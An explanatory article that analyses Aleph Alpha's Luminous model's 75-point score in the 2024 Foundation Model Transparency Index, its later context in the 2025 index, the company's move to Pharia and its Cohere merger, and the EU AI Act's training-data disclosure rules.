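Luminous and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 shared second place in the May 2024 edition with 75 points, ten behind StarCoder and 17 above the average. IBM's Granite was fourth with 64. Bommasani and colleagues publish subtotals for each developer, which show where Luminous gained its 17-point lead over the average.

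| Domain | Luminous | Average of the 14 developers | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream (32) | 21 | 14.8 | 32 |
| Model (33) | 25 | 20.3 | 25 |
| Downstream (35) | 29 | 22.9 | 28 |
| Total (100) | 75 | 57.9 | 85 |

Luminous scored about six points above the average developer upstream, six downstream and five in the model domain. The downstream lead is the most unusual, because scores there ranged only from 18 to 29, compared with 1 to 32 upstream. Luminous and Jurassic-2 shared the top downstream score. Luminous also tied for first in the model domain, so StarCoder's overall win came entirely from the upstream questions.

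Even Aleph Alpha's upstream score is less surprising than closed developers' poor record in 2023 would suggest, because three other closed developers scored about as well in 2024. Of the eight closed developers that year, IBM, AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer earned between 20 and 22 upstream points, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon earned between 3 and 7. All four companies in the higher group sell mainly to businesses, whose purchasing departments ask a lot of questions. Amazon's model was also aimed at businesses, but Amazon earned only 3 points.

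AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 has the same subtotal as Luminous in all three domains and the same mark on 86 of the 100 questions. Among the other 14, AI21 Labs earned points for naming its data sources and explaining how it chose them, while Aleph Alpha earned points for disclosing the location and legal protection of its data workers.

Luminous missed 25 points, including four that no developer earned. Those four were for disclosing the market sectors a model affected, the individuals it affected, usage reports and the geography of its users.

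### What explains the lead?

In the Luminous report, 36 of the 75 points carry the "new disclosure" label, meaning that Aleph Alpha had not published the information before. The other 39 rest on information that was already public. Bommasani and colleagues found that new information added 14.2 points to the average developer's score, which would have been about 44 without it. Aleph Alpha was therefore about five points below average on information that was public when the edition began.

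This comparison is a little harsh on Aleph Alpha, because eight of the other developers had been through the first edition and had several months to publish answers to questions they already knew. Even so, the ranking mostly reflects how much Aleph Alpha was willing to disclose when asked, not how open it had been with the public until then.

The next edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), supports this reading. It found that companies scored considerably higher if they wrote their own reports and worked with the researchers to improve them, and concluded that scores depend heavily on the effort a company puts in.

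Another possible explanation is that Aleph Alpha collected points for things it didn't do. About ten of its points fit this description. The company reported that it:

- added no synthetic data and did not filter out harmful content (two points);
- had no software dependencies beyond the core ones (one point);
- had no means of detecting text written by Luminous (one point);
- set no limits of its own on the model's behaviour (three points);
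- shared no usage data, kept no change log and had received no government inquiries (three points).

The average developer earned 6.2 of these ten points, either by describing a practice or by reporting that it had none. Without these questions, Luminous would have 65 points out of 90 and the average developer about 52, so the lead would shrink from 17 points to 13. Reported absences therefore account for roughly four points of the lead. Some of these absences may also be new disclosures, so the two effects can't be added together.

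The researchers gave such points because they were measuring disclosure, and "we don't do this" is a disclosure. It can be useful, since a customer who knows that nobody filtered the training data can plan for it. The researchers also required explicit statements so that anyone could repeat the scoring without guessing what a company had meant. The rule makes some points much easier to earn than others, though. A small company that has received no government inquiries can say so in one sentence, while a large company might have to consult its lawyers.

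Finally, the scorers were generous. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge a "low bar for awarding points" on many questions, and they were considering rounding half-points down in future. Luminous probably benefited from this when it received the point for full external access to the model. The other six models that earned that point had weights anyone could download, whereas Aleph Alpha gave its weights only to some customers and the researchers classed it as closed.

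The effect of this generosity is hard to measure because the scorers did not mark which points they had rounded up. It applied to all 14 developers, so it better explains why Luminous scored as high as 75 than why it beat most of the others. Still, lenient scoring probably favours a company that tries to answer nearly every question over one that leaves questions blank.

Relying on the companies' own answers could make scores too low or too high. The researchers assumed that companies "know their own documentation best". In the first edition, they had sometimes found material in a company's documents that the company itself hadn't thought good enough for a point. The new method ruled this out, which if anything hurt Aleph Alpha, since a blank answer scored zero. But the scorers also accepted an energy figure for Luminous that conflicts with the one in the later model card. The index paper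 mistakenly gives Aleph Alpha six or more points for data, but this did not inflate the total, which adds up to 75 only with four.

### Was Luminous really Aleph Alpha's model?

The harshest criticism came nine months after the scores, from Mark Dingemanse, who writes for the European Open Source AI Index. In an article headed "the language model that wasn't", Dingemanse (2025) wrote that Luminous was "certainly not" transparent, and questioned whether it was a working model and whether Aleph Alpha had built it itself.

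Dingemanse's index measures openness, roughly whether outsiders can get hold of a model and the materials behind it. His complaint about Luminous's transparency is right by that standard, since the public could download neither the weights nor the data. The Stanford index measures what a company discloses, and a company can do well on one index and badly on the other. IBM's Granite scored 95 out of 100 on the Stanford index in December 2025 but ranked only around 70th of more than 120 entries in the August 2026 version of the openness index.

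Dingemanse also assumed that the Stanford team had scored Luminous from the documentation on Aleph Alpha's website. The team had scored the company's own answers, about half of them new. This explains how a model he found so elusive could rank so high. His suspicion could still be right, because a company that had relabelled someone else's model could also have made up its answers. In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, Bommasani and colleagues concede that they cannot check "what model sits behind an API".

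Still, the suspicion is probably wrong. The doubt about whether Luminous worked is easier to settle, because Stanford ran all three Luminous models through HELM, which requires a working model. HELM's raw outputs are also public, so a sceptic could check whether they match those of other models.

The evidence about who trained the model is indirect. Samuel Weinbach, one of Aleph Alpha's founders, co-wrote the 2022 paper on GPT-NeoX-20B, an openly released language model with 20 billion parameters. He had thus worked on a large model around the time Luminous came out. Aleph Alpha researchers also published a 2023 paper on attention manipulation, a technique that changes calculations inside the model. A company that only passed requests to another provider's API couldn't offer it. Some customers also had the Luminous weights on their own machines.

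Aleph Alpha seems unlikely to have licensed the weights from another organisation. Very few could have supplied a model of this size in five European languages in April 2022, and it would be odd for none of them to have mentioned it since. Dingemanse doesn't name a possible supplier. His argument rests on the lack of demos and documentation by early 2025, but a withdrawn product would probably lack them too.

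### The stricter index of December 2025

Aleph Alpha was not scored again. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies for the third edition and scored 13. They name Aleph Alpha as an example of a developer that had dramatically changed its business model since 2024. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Bommasani and colleagues. The researchers compiled the information on six of the 13 scored companies themselves, partly with the help of an AI agent.

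The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Much of the drop comes from the choice of companies. Four of the 13 were new and scored badly, with DeepSeek at 32, Alibaba at 26, and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. The nine companies in both editions fell six points on average, from 55 to 49, on a harder set of questions. Within this group, Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29, while IBM gained 31.

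Luminous would probably have scored lower on the 2025 questions. The 2024 edition had 20 questions on the model's basic properties, the time and compute needed to run it, and its limitations, risks and trustworthiness, and Luminous earned 16 of those points. Wan and colleagues reduced these topics to nine questions in 2025. They still asked 20 questions about training data and the people who prepare it, where Luminous had earned only 10 of 21 points in 2024.

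The data questions also became more specific. Developers now had to name their five largest sources of each kind, such as public datasets and licensed data, identify their web crawler, and explain how a website could opt out. Aleph Alpha would have lost several points here for answering "Not disclosed." But one new question was about the subject areas the data covers, and the table of source types in the Luminous model card might have been a start on an answer.

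AI21 Labs had very similar results in 2024, so its next score gives a rough idea of what might have happened to Aleph Alpha. It fell from 75 to 66 but still came third. The score fell partly because AI21 no longer disclosed its training compute, energy use or emissions, all of which it had revealed a year earlier. Disclosing something once in answer to a questionnaire doesn't commit a company to disclosing it for its next model.

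The 2025 results also support the idea that business customers matter. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other companies. They and Amazon averaged about five times as many upstream points as the rest. Aleph Alpha's position in 2024 fits this pattern.

### Pharia, Cohere and the missing list of sources

By the time of the third edition, Aleph Alpha had long since moved on from Luminous. People close to the company told Fortune in September 2024 that slow decisions and the pressure of being a national champion had held it back. Jonas Andrulis agreed that it should have moved faster, but he said that "nobody knows how to build business models that make any sense" and thought Aleph Alpha's strategy was ahead of its rivals'.

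Aleph Alpha's new strategy was to sell the PhariaAI software package, which included the company's own Pharia-1 models. Andrulis promised in the announcement that every aspect of development and deployment would be "transparent, auditable". Pharia-1 was more open than Luminous in at least one respect, because the public could download its weights. Dingemanse placed it in the middle of his index and called it more of an open-weights model than a truly open-source one. By August 2026 it was around 50th in the index.

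In September 2026 Aleph Alpha agreed to merge with Cohere, a language model developer that also sells mainly to businesses. Cohere has less of a record on disclosure. It declined to take part in the second Stanford index and was not scored in the third, and its model Command A is third from the bottom of the European openness list. If the merged company follows Cohere's habits, it probably won't publish another report as detailed as the one on Luminous.

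They may not have to rely on its goodwill, at least for information about the training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on, using a template with a section for the main data collections. This applies to free, open-source models too. Wan and colleagues count the Act's transparency rules among the policies that drew on the first edition of their index.

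The duty to publish a summary took effect in August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027. Pharia-1, released in August 2024, has the later deadline. Aleph Alpha's next model, Kolibri, was released in October 2026, so if it counts as a general-purpose model, its provider had to publish a summary by the day of release.

Luminous Supreme would have been covered as well. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model that generates language as general-purpose if its training took more than 1E+23 FLOP, and Aleph Alpha reported about three times that. But the company deprecated Luminous in 2024. If the model is off the market before August 2027, the law will probably never require anyone to publish the list of sources that Aleph Alpha left out of its transparency report.
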